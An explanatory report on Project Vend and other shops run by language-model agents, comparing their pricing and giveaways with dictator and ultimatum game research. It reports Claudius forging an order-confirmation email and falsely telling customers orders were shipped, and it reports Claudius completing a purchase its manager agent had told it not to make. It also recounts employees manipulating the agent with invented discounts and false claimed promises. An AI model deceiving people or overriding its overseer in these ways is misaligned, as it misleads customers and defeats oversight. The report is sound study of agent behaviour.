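# Project Vend and other shops run by language models, compared with the models' play in bargaining games

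## The shop trials and the two bargaining games

In Project Vend, Anthropic put a version of its AI model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first phase ran for about a month in spring 2025, and the shop consisted of a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic later added machines in New York and London. Its partner in the project, the start-up Andon Labs, has since put language models in charge of other vending machines, a shop and a café. The goods and money are real, and the model decides what to stock, sets prices and answers customers.

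The first shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. But *Project Vend*, the company's account of the shop's first month, reports that Claudius gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave some items away. This could have been generosity, if Claudius knew what it was giving up and put some weight on the customer's gain. It may instead have been gullible, giving in to pressure and implausible stories that a firmer seller would have dismissed. Or it may just have been bad at the job, since a shopkeeper who never looks up the cost of a cube can lose money on it without meaning to be generous. These explanations call for different fixes, since showing a seller its costs helps if it is careless but does little if it believes whatever customers tell it.

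It would also help to know how a model will treat customers before it runs a shop. Economists have studied giving and bargaining for decades with two short games, the dictator game and the ultimatum game, and researchers now test language models with them too. If a model's game profile (its typical offers, gifts and rejections) predicted how it would treat customers, a developer could learn in minutes what took Anthropic a month. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict behaviour outside the test.

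### How a language model keeps a shop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools. The surrounding software gives the model a list of actions, such as a web search, and the model requests one by writing in a set format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. When an Anthropic employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius used its search tool and quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods.

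The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anyone talks to it, is largely what turns such a loop into a shopkeeper. According to its prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, should generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The rest was practical information about how many products fit in a slot, where the stock was, and what Andon Labs charged per hour for physical labour. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published contains no rule about discounts and no minimum margin.

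Claudius talked to customers over Slack, an office messaging service, and could change the prices at the checkout. It also had an email tool that could not send real email. Messages went instead to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesalers, though nobody made this apparent to the model.

The shop's full history would not have fit in Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Claudius therefore had tools for writing and rereading notes, on balances and projected cash flow for instance. It lost any information that had left the context window and was not in a note. This makes its character harder to judge. At one point, Claudius conceded that its employee discount made little sense and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It is hard to tell from outside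 whether it had forgotten the plan or given in.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes newer Claude models with better scaffolding, which means the prompts, tools, memory and procedures built around a model so that it can do a job. The simplest change was that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item. Results improved, but Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and kept adjusting them during the phase, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each change contributed. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping in either phase.

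Scaffolding complicates the comparison between the shops and the games. A bargaining game can test a model with almost no scaffolding, whereas a shop tests the model and its scaffolding together. If a game poorly predicts how a model runs a shop, the game may have measured the wrong trait, or a cost display in the shop may have overridden the right one.

### Who runs the trials

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, were high school classmates in Sweden. Petersson launched the company in late 2023 and Backlund joined the next year, according to the news site Observer. Backlund told the site that they wanted to address the risks of AI and show its capabilities, and that he thinks too little is done to measure what the systems can do. Before any of the real shops, the company built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for months or a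 year.

In Project Vend, Anthropic supplied the model, the premises and the customers, while Andon Labs built the hardware and software and restocked the shelves. By August 2025, according to its *Safety Report* (2025), Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 users and six different language models. The seven seem to include some of Anthropic's machines, since agents in the report's examples trade as "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business.

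Both companies have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells the model it was assessing, and Petersson has described his company's vision as automating every part of an organisation. But both have published much embarrassing material about their agents, which suggests some candour. The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs found several such attempts at every site on most days. Andon Labs welcomes this as free red teaming (deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses) but concedes that it makes the trials somewhat less realistic. A corner shop does not have customers like these, so the office trials probably overstate how much ordinary customers would have extracted.

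Both companies lean towards the same explanation for the giveaways. Andon Labs called all its agents very sycophantic, meaning that they tended to agree with and try to please whoever they were talking to. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led the models to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is plausible, but it doesn't separate generosity from gullibility, and either could lead a model to give things away.

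### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A divider who cares only about money keeps all of it.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts any positive amount. A proposer who also cares only about money and foresees this offers the smallest positive amount the rules allow.

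People play differently. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers, giving up their own share. *Social preferences across different populations* pooled 144 dictator game results and found an average gift of 25.3%, compared with an average offer of 41.5% in 96 ultimatum game results. Averages in individual dictator studies ranged from about 6% to 47%. A later meta-analysis, *Taking games* (Flage, 2025), found a similar dictator average of 27.5%. It also found that people left the other player more, about 35.5%, when they were taking money from that player instead of giving it.

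The gap of sixteen points between the games is informative, because the main difference between them is the responder's power to say no. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, wrote down the proposer's problem as choosing the offer X that maximises

u(M − X) × F(X)

where M is the sum on the table, u is the value that the proposer places on the money left over, and F(X) is the proposer's own estimate of the chance that the other side accepts X. A higher offer leaves less to keep and makes agreement likelier. Most responders reject offers of 20% or less, so a thoroughly selfish proposer who knows this might well offer 40%. A high ultimatum offer is therefore weak evidence of kindness.

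The dictator's gift is better evidence, though Hoffman and colleagues gave reasons to be careful with that as well. They ran a version in which no one, the experimenters included, could find out what any particular dictator had given. About two thirds of the dictators then gave nothing. Much of the ordinary 25% may be a wish to look decent in front of somebody. (The gap between the games also depends on where people play them. *Social preferences across different populations* found it large in rich countries and too small to be sure of in the poorest.)

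### A sale as a division of surplus

A sale has the same skeleton. Say a good costs the seller c and is worth v to the buyer. If they trade, the two of them together are better off by v − c, the surplus, and the price p decides who gets how much of it. The seller gains p − c, so the seller's share is

(p − c) / (v − c)

and the buyer has the rest. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, used this measure in a trading experiment of their own.

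In an invented example, a bag of nuts costs the shop $1 and a customer would pay up to $3, so the surplus is $2. A self-interested seller who knew this would charge $2.99. At $2.50, the customer gets a quarter of the surplus, about what a typical player gives away in the dictator game. At $2.20, the customer gets 40%, the typical offer in the ultimatum game. At $1, the seller gets none of it.

A seller who posts a price and refuses to haggle is the proposer in an ultimatum game, and a customer who leaves without buying has rejected the offer. When the customer names a price and threatens to leave, the seller becomes the responder, and a self-interested seller would accept anything above $1. Hoffman and colleagues also turned the dictator game into a sale by committing the buyer in advance to pay whatever the seller asked.

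The games stop resembling the shop when the price falls below cost. At 50 cents the seller's share of the surplus is −25%, and if the bag is free it is −50%. Neither game allows a negative share, since even a dictator who gives everything away finishes with zero. Claudius was notable for selling below cost and giving items away, so forecasting the shop's behavior from the games requires extrapolating beyond what they measure.

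Another difference, probably a bigger one, is what the players know. In the standard games both players know the size of the sum. In a shop the seller rarely knows the buyer's value v, and Claudius sometimes quoted prices without having looked up the cost c. Huang and colleagues tested how such ignorance affects people by having 374 subjects trade for 30 rounds, with each buyer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller. In the last ten rounds, sellers got 39.0% of the available surplus when both sides knew the value and the cost, and 31.9% when each side knew only its own number. Buyers who knew that the seller could not see their value bid lower, and sellers tended to give them the benefit of the doubt. Fairness therefore has less influence on the price when nobody can see what a fair price would be. An agent running a shop also has to find the sum before it can divide it. Skipping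 that step is incompetence, which a dictator game can't detect because it tells the player the sum.

Hoffman and colleagues gave some pairs $10 to divide and gave others the same $10 as a sale, in which one person named a price and the other circled BUY or NOT BUY. First movers offered significantly less when they were sellers. Because of this effect, *Social preferences across different populations* excluded every study that called its players buyers and sellers. The familiar 40% is therefore likely too high a benchmark for a human shopkeeper, and even more so for an agent with written instructions to make a profit. Both meta-analyses that cover the ultimatum game also excluded play for pretend money, and a language model cannot spend what it wins.

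Real customers also come back. *Ultimatum Game*, an explainer that uses the sale of a used car as its example, notes that such a sale can involve reputation and several rounds of offers. Sales in Anthropic's office involved both. Customers could keep pressing Claudius over Slack, and many used its earlier discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them.

### The trials at a glance

Trials with other customers followed the office machines. Anthropic gave Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and the business went bankrupt.

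Andon Labs then opened a shop and a café to the public. An agent named Luna has run Andon Market in San Francisco since it opened on 10 April 2026, and customers pick up a telephone to ask it for prices, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). In Stockholm, the company gave the agent Mona a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

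The outcomes in the table need some care to interpret, because profit is a poor measure of exploitability, or how readily an agent gives up value in response to pressure, flattery or false claims. After five months, Luna's shop had taken in about $20,000 and run up a similar bill for the AI itself, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Rent for the same period, at $7,500 a month, comes to $37,500, so the shop would have lost money even if Luna had never given anyone a discount. One of the complaints against the shop is that it charges too much, at $48 for a $25 book.

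| Place | Dates | Agent and model | Customers | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's San Francisco office | About a month in spring 2025 | Claudius, on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic employees | Lost money through discounts, gifts and sales below cost | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, New York and London | Second half of 2025 | Claudius, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | Anthropic employees | Few loss-making weeks by the end, but still easy to fool | Anthropic |
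| Seven machines in offices of AI and related companies (apparently including Anthropic's) | Up to August 2025 | Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | More than 500 users | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit | Andon Labs |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Late 2025 | Claudius, in the set-ups of both phases | Journalists | Gave away its stock and went bankrupt | Slashdot |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Since 10 April 2026 | Luna, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | The public | A little over $60,000 of $100,000 left by mid-September 2026 | etailment |
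| Andon Café, Stockholm | Since spring 2026 | Mona | The public | About $1,068 in sales in the first week | Observer |

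## Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's office, spring 2025

Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* (2025). Andon Labs had built the first version of Claudius in about three days by replacing the simulated parts of Vending-Bench's code with real ones, its founders recalled in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* (2026).

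Backlund expected Claudius to curate snacks by noticing which sold better, buying more of those and occasionally trying something new. Petersson wanted an entrepreneur. If someone requested an unusual item, he reasoned, an entrepreneur might stock it once five other people had asked for it too. Neither founder had designed the shop to take individual orders, but Anthropic's employees could write to Claudius on Slack, so they ordered things anyway, and Claudius got them. Petersson says that it behaved "more like an assistant".

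Unlike a shop that only posts prices on a shelf, Claudius had to quote prices to individual customers who could negotiate, and it made most of its concessions in those conversations.

### From a Slack message to the fridge

Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of a video that Anthropic made about the project, follows a special order for Swedish sweets. An employee asks for them on Slack. Claudius searches for the product, emails wholesalers and quotes the employee a price. If the employee agrees, Claudius places the order, and Andon Labs' staff collect the delivery and load it into the machine. Claudius then sends a message that the sweets are ready, and the employee picks them up and pays.

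Claudius had only part of this information. Its wholesalers were really Andon Labs, and its bank account was an entry in the company's database that grew when customers paid, Backlund explained on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* (2025). Andon Labs also reviewed the larger purchases. Backlund called these checks lenient, but said the company would stop something like a $6,000 titanium cube. The checks therefore limited the shop's losses regardless of Claudius's judgment.

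Besides the profit goal and the bankruptcy rule, the system prompt included an instruction not to order far more than would fit, which was about ten items per slot and thirty of each product in storage. It described Andon Labs' staff as "kind humans" who would answer questions for free. Anthropic separately told Claudius that it did not have to stick to ordinary office snacks. The published part of the prompt contained no warning that customers might lie.

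### Discounts for the asking

Employees talked Claudius into many discount codes over Slack. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project in Anthropic's frontier red team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), told TIME in June 2025 that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness. An employee would learn that a colleague had a code and complain about being left out.

Pointing out that another customer got a discount is a clever argument to use on a shopkeeper, because it gets stronger every time it works. The first person to ask for a discount code has to think of a reason, but everyone after that can truthfully point to the first person. A shop can stop this by refusing everybody or by keeping to a rule about who qualifies, but Claudius did neither.

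Other employees made things up. One told Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and needed a code for their followers, according to the transcript. Claudius created a code for 10% off. When somebody bought an expensive item and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. Other employees soon claimed to be influencers as well. Plenty of businesses pay people who bring in customers, but a business would want to know whether the influencer had any followers, and it would keep the reward smaller than the profit on the sale.

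The journalist Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?* (2026), his New Yorker report from inside the company, that some employees invented their own discount codes and Claudius accepted them. One employee got 100% off.

Claudius's habit of cutting prices it had already quoted is hard to justify as a sales tactic. A discount can increase profit if it brings in a buyer who would otherwise have stayed away, but a customer who has asked the shop to find a particular item and received a quote would probably have bought it without one.

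In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* (2025), Logan Graham, the head of the red team, described a related trick in which one of his staff got $200 out of Claudius by falsely claiming that it had already committed to a discount. Graham placed such scams in the shop's early days without giving a date. The sum is about as much as the shop lost in the whole first phase, so this one may well have happened in the months just after it. The trick worked because Claudius depended on its notes for much of the shop's history, and a seller that knows its records are incomplete can't easily deny having made a promise.

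Claudius also gave items away, ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Petersson remembers somebody who told Claudius that they were very poor and had lost their food stamps (American government help with buying groceries), and got a free bag of crisps. He presented this as an exception, saying that Claudius was fairly robust against familiar tricks, such as claiming that a grandmother will die unless the model obeys. Backlund agreed that Claudius usually resisted attempts of one or two messages, but said that it always ended up believing people who spent ten or more messages building up a story.

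The evidence on whether Claudius was generous or gullible is mixed. The employees who complained about fairness were mostly telling the truth, since their colleagues did have discount codes, so Claudius wasn't being fooled when it gave in to them. These cases are the best evidence that it had something like a taste for equal treatment. The invented codes and the invented promise suggest gullibility, because a seller who wrongly believes it owes a customer a discount may grant it out of honesty rather than kindness. Giving away the crisps took some generosity and some gullibility, because Claudius had to believe an unlikely story and care about it.

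It is unclear how often any of this happened. Anthropic writes that Claudius gave away "some items", while TIME, after talking to the researchers, reported that it did so frequently. Anthropic has not published counts of the codes, discounts or gifts, or of the requests for discounts that Claudius turned down. The number of refusals is arguably more important, because the anecdotes would be much the same whether Claudius gave in to nine customers in ten or only to the most persistent.

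### The 25% staff discount

Claudius offered Anthropic's employees 25% off. An employee eventually questioned this, on the grounds that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If 99% of customers pay 25% less, the average price falls by almost 25%, and the discount has become a general price cut. For an item that costs the shop c and has a list price of p, each discounted sale brings in

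0.75p − c

which is positive only if the list price is more than a third above cost. Suppose that a drink costs the shop $2. At a list price of $3, the discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. At a list price of $2.50, the shop loses 12.5 cents on every can it sells to an employee.

A staff discount costs a normal shop little, because staff are a small fraction of its customers and everybody else pays full price. Almost all of Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, so almost nobody paid full price. Claudius could have kept the discount without losing money by raising every list price by a third, but there is no sign that it considered this.

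Claudius began its reply to the employee with "You make an excellent point!" and said that such a concentrated customer base brought both opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it abandoned the plan within days.

The exchange makes simple ignorance a less convincing explanation, because Claudius could restate the problem and propose the right remedy. But it seems to have had no tendency to stick to the remedy when the next person asked for a code. It may have agreed with the employee who criticised the discounts, and with the employees who wanted them, because each was the person it was talking to at the time. That would be sycophancy in the ordinary sense, and the announcement would be a concession to the critic, just as the codes were concessions to the employees who asked for them.

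### The tungsten cubes

One employee asked Claudius, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, an extremely dense metal. Lewis-Kraus gives the size as one inch. Other employees joined in, and ordering cubes from a refrigerator became an office meme. Claudius started to describe a line of business as "specialty metal items". According to TIME, Claudius ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic's staff now use the cubes as paperweights.

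Claudius sold the cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without doing any research. Anthropic thinks they could have been high-margin goods, which is plausible. People who want a heavy cube they have no use for, because their colleagues have one, are unlikely to compare prices.

Claudius must have known it was losing money when it gave a cube to the legal influencer, but it may well not have known when it sold cubes for less than it had paid. The 40 or so cubes therefore shouldn't all be counted as gifts. The free cube is evidence about what Claudius was willing to give up, while most of the others are evidence about whether it checked its costs.

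Metal cubes seem to explain most of the shop's losses. Its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, TIME reports. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop on its chart to Claudius buying a large number of metal cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid. The Decoder describes a decline after Claudius bought cubes, a brief recovery and then a second, sharper fall. Lewis-Kraus adds that on one day in April an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth about $1,000 that morning, it lost about $170 that day, out of a total loss of a little over $200.

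On these figures the discount codes, which make for better stories, may have cost rather little. But the chart only tracks the total, and ordinary profits on drinks and snacks would have covered up part of what the codes cost. Nobody outside the two companies can separate the price of Claudius's kindness from the price of its carelessness. (The employee who played the influencer says in the video that they think the shop went "into the red" after the run on coupons. This must mean that it was making losses, since it finished the month well short of bankruptcy.)

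### Mistakes that did nobody any good

If Claudius had only ever erred in its customers' favour, generosity would be a natural explanation for the whole month. It didn't.

The clearest case is a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six-pack sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It passed up a profit of about $85, less delivery costs, which is around two fifths of what the shop lost that month. Claudius neither took the $100, as a greedy shopkeeper would have, nor got hold of the drink and charged perhaps $20 for it, as a generous one would have.

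The reply is close to what Petersson had hoped for from an entrepreneur, who would note an unusual request and wait to see whether anyone else wanted the same thing. That policy is reasonable when a customer wants the shop to stock something at the normal price, but it makes no sense when the customer is offering more than six times the retail price for a single pack. Claudius also hardly followed the policy elsewhere, as its purchase of 40 cubes shows.

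Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 from a fridge next to one where employees could take the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius kept the price the same. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Claudius did whatever people told it to. One possible reason is that the customer offered advice but made no request for a helpful assistant to fulfil.

Claudius was also slow to charge more when it could have. It reordered products when stock ran low, but Anthropic reports only one time that it raised a price because demand was high, when Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. Codes and concessions lowered its prices throughout the month.

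For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments through the app Venmo to an account it had made up. As with the Irn-Bru, it is hard to see who gained from this. Claudius was still managing its stock carelessly in May. When Lewis-Kraus first visited that month, a few weeks after the end of the chart, the fridge held Japanese cider and a mouldering bag of potatoes.

In the August 2025 interview, Backlund described another habit, though he didn't say which month it occurred in. When customers asked about an order, Claudius would readily tell them it was on its way, even if it had not yet contacted the supplier. Andon Labs once challenged it to produce the confirmation for such an order, and Claudius wrote itself an email that looked like a confirmation and forwarded it. Backlund was unsure how much of this was deception and how much was forgetfulness or hallucination (a model's confident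 production of false information), although the forged email is hard to attribute to forgetfulness. The habit also bears on whether Claudius's discounts were a sign of generosity. A false reassurance gives the customer nothing, and an agent that cared about what its customers ended up with would have had a reason to email the supplier. A disposition only to give pleasing answers would explain both the reassurances and the discounts.

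### What Claudius refused, and what it did well

Claudius refused Anthropic employees who tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. A researcher told TIME that it refused to sell methamphetamine. According to Lewis-Kraus, when somebody asked for broadswords and flails, it replied that medieval weapons "aren't suitable for a vending machine".

These refusals rule out the simplest explanation of the giveaways, that Claudius was unable to disappoint anyone. It refused to sell drugs but still gave discounts to people who asked. The obvious difference is that AI companies train their models at length to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a model trained as a helpful assistant tends to treat a discount as one more thing to help with. Anthropic itself suspects that this training caused the giveaways. However, a request for methamphetamine is easy to recognise,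 and Backlund's remark about ten-message stories suggests that Claudius was weakest when the customer took time to build a case. Neither company has said whether anyone tried that hard to buy something forbidden.

Claudius searched the web well and found suppliers for many of the speciality goods that employees asked for. It also took up sensible suggestions. When an employee proposed that it rely on advance orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to the whole Slack channel. Advance orders make unsold stock much less likely, because the shop has a buyer before it pays the wholesaler. The service could have made the tungsten cubes profitable if Claudius had also had a rule that the price must exceed the wholesaler's quote.

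Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, though it thought most of the failures fixable.

The strangest episode of the month began on 31 March, when Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly deciding that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

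### One month with Anthropic's staff

Andon Labs' founders disagree about how much the customers distorted the result. Petersson thinks a machine in the office of an AI company is probably less realistic than the simulation. He argues that nobody would try to trick the machine if its customers were members of the public who didn't know a language model ran it. Backlund doubts this, because he thinks people will mess with any agent they can chat to, wherever it is.

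They may both be right, since Petersson is imagining a machine that doesn't talk. Almost every giveaway in the first phase came out of a conversation, so Claudius would have had few chances to be kind or credulous if it had run a silent machine with a price on each slot. It could still have priced things below cost. It is unclear how a talking shop would do with ordinary customers, who would care more about getting free snacks than about having a story to tell.

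Another limitation is that Anthropic ran this set-up once, with one model. In Andon Labs' simulation, every model that the company first tested had some runs that went badly off course, so the same model with the same instructions could have had a noticeably better or worse month. Customers also copied each other, which made the result depend more on chance. The fairness complaints began after one customer got a discount code, and people posed as influencers after someone else had done so successfully. The tungsten cubes, which seem to account for most of the money lost, began as one employee's joke. If that employee had asked for crisps instead, Claudius might have finished the month close to its original $1,000 with exactly the same character.

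## Newer Claude models and an AI manager in Anthropic's offices

Anthropic kept the shop open after the first month and, over the second half of 2025, gave Claudius newer models, better tools, stricter instructions, a manager and machines in two more cities. By the end of the year the shop had mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk it into some very odd things.

### Tools for the mistakes of the first month

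Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added no new classifiers (separate programs that screen messages for manipulation) or other sophisticated defences, so Claudius had to rely on the model's own judgment to recognise manipulation.

Most of the new tools addressed a problem from the spring. Besides the display of what each item had cost, Claudius got a web browser for comparing suppliers' prices and delivery times. Payment links let it collect money before ordering an item, which protects a shop from customers who request something unusual and never pick it up.

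Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer relationship management system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Such records matter more for a language model than for a human shopkeeper. If Claudius faced another invented promise like the one that had cost it $200, it could at least search for a record of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius regularly did so. Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase before it went through.

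Backlund told Latent Space about a further change. The original Claudius was a single agent that might have ten Slack conversations going at once, and it had to switch between half-finished orders whenever a new message arrived. Andon Labs split it into several branches of the same agent, each handling its own thread and sharing some memory with the others, so that customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper. This should reduce confusion, but it may help less with gullibility, because each branch mostly sees one customer's version of events.

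A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Many of its products made a decent profit, though it sold hats with the shop's own brand name very cheaply, for reasons Anthropic hasn't worked out. Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube. Making a profit on them became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Anthropic had guessed in the spring that the cubes could be high-margin goods, and was right about some of them.

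### A modest profit

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. In the company's video about the project, which Learning Library transcribed, a speaker says the shop made "a modest amount of money" over the second part of the experiment. The Decoder called the business "now profitable", a little stronger than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic also conceded, in a joke about its international expansion, that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

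Other accounts vary with the speaker and the occasion. In November 2025, Logan Graham of the red team told CBS News that Claudius had lost "quite a bit of money" because employees kept scamming it, though he was probably counting the early months. The following June, Petersson said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better now (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures, and he was speaking at a conference for chief operating officers. He advised them to let an AI run a shadow copy of their companies to see how close they were to being replaced.

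All of these accounts rely on Anthropic and Andon Labs for information about the shop's finances. It is also unclear whether the profits were calculated after subtracting the costs of running the models and of human labour. So "modest" seems about right, but it does not mean that the shop would have supported itself.

One employee's message is a small sign that prices had gone up. Graham showed CBS the message, in which the employee asked why on earth they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. That is $12.50 per 100 grams. A special order of one bag can be expensive to deliver, so the price may not have included a large profit, but Claudius probably wouldn't have insisted on it in its first month.

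### Seymour Cash

The most conspicuous addition was a manager, Seymour Cash, the chief executive of the vending business. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius wasn't prioritizing the finances. When people asked for something for free, the natural answer for a helpful assistant was yes. He and Backlund therefore created a second agent to monitor Claudius, and firmly instructed it to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first.

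Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy. Graham said on CBS News that they negotiated with each other until they agreed on a price to offer an employee.

In one message that Anthropic published, Seymour congratulates Claudius on $408.75 in revenue, reminds it of a $15,000 target for the quarter and lays down two rules. All financial decisions need the manager's approval, and nothing may sell at a margin below 50%. (Seymour also gets the subtraction wrong. With $2,649.20 already earned, the shop was $12,350.80 short of its target, and Seymour put the gap at $12,287.25.)

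The margin is the share of the price that the shop keeps after paying for the goods. If an item costs c and sells for p, the rule requires

(p − c) / p ≥ 0.5

which means that the price must be at least twice the cost. This is a demanding rule. If Claudius priced a $2 drink at $4, exactly at the limit, its old 25% staff discount would bring the price down to $3 and the margin down to a third. An agent that kept to the rule could hardly have offered discounts to nearly everyone.

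After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied over one hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Did the shop give away less in total? Anthropic published the changes but not the starting numbers, and the answer depends on them. Let D, G, R and C stand for what discounts, free items, refunds and credits cost the shop before Seymour. If the average size of each stayed the same, total giveaways fell only if

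0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C

Suppose, to invent some figures, that discounts had been costing the shop $250 a month and free items $60. The manager's cuts to both then saved $230 a month. If refunds and credits had been costing $50 each, their increase under the manager cost an extra $150, and the shop gained $80 a month overall. If they had been costing $100 each, the increase cost an extra $300, and the shop lost $70 a month overall. Anthropic suspects something closer to the second case, since it says the business may have started making money in spite of the manager.

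Refunds may have risen partly because the shop had more machines and probably more customers by then, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted the counts for this. Collecting payment before ordering also creates refunds, because a customer who has paid in advance is owed money if the item never arrives, while one who pays on collection is not. These changes may explain some of the tripling, though probably not all of it.

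Seymour's rules were about prices, which refunds and credits don't change, so Claudius could sell something at the required margin and hand the money back afterwards. Claudius seems to have been as eager to please as before and to have lost only its usual way of doing it. If it had given things away in the spring only because it didn't know its costs, showing it those costs should have ended the giveaways rather than shifted them to refunds and credits. But some of the refunds may have gone to customers who invented complaints, which would be gullibility again. Giving out store credit freely was also dangerous, as Andon Labs learned when customers of one of its other office machines bought $50 credits for $1.

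Seymour may not have caused the fall in discounts. It approved eight requests in nine, so it could have cut discounts by 80% only if nearly all its refusals were about discounts, or if Claudius largely stopped asking. Claudius might have stopped because it expected Seymour to refuse, but it might also have stopped because Anthropic had improved its instructions or because fewer customers were pressing it.

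### Two agents with the same judgment

Backlund described to Latent Space how the approvals came about. Seymour would start out tough and watch the margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, Seymour would agree to make an exception, and after enough messages the two would hold the same view.

A second opinion is useful to the extent that the two parties make different mistakes. Suppose Claudius wrongly wants to grant 30% of the requests it gets. If Seymour were also wrong 30% of the time, but independently, both would be wrong about only 9% of requests. If Seymour were wrong about exactly the same requests as Claudius, both would be wrong about 30%, and the manager would only add delay. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. A speaker in the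 company's video says having Claude in both jobs was perhaps "just too similar".

Seymour was also at a disadvantage because it heard about customers' requests from Claudius, which already sympathised with the customers and argued their case.

Petersson hypothesizes that both agents are still the helpful assistants they were trained to be, whatever their prompts tell them to be. He thinks they drift back towards that training when they talk to each other for hours and their context windows fill up with their own messages instead of news from outside. This would explain the nights when Anthropic's staff woke up to find that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In one such exchange, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had brought in $527. Andon Labs once sorted the agents' messages by similarity of meaning and found a cluster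 of religious and existential ones.

More forceful prompting eventually stopped the nightly rambling, so instructions could override at least some of these tendencies. Backlund also thinks the manager could have been made to work better in many ways. A manager built on a different company's model would have been a good test of whether the shared model caused the problems, but Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

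By 2026, Backlund said, the agents were running on the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled everyday requests and had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. They could also buy things from Amazon themselves. Once, Seymour told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius was already at the checkout and reported the completed order just below the message. Seymour replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

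### Checking the price before quoting it

Anthropic gives more of the credit to prompting Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it replied to a request. In the first month, Claudius had tended to answer at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. With the checks, prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes it made. It describes the lesson as a rediscovery of bureaucracy, in which checklists serve as a kind of institutional memory.

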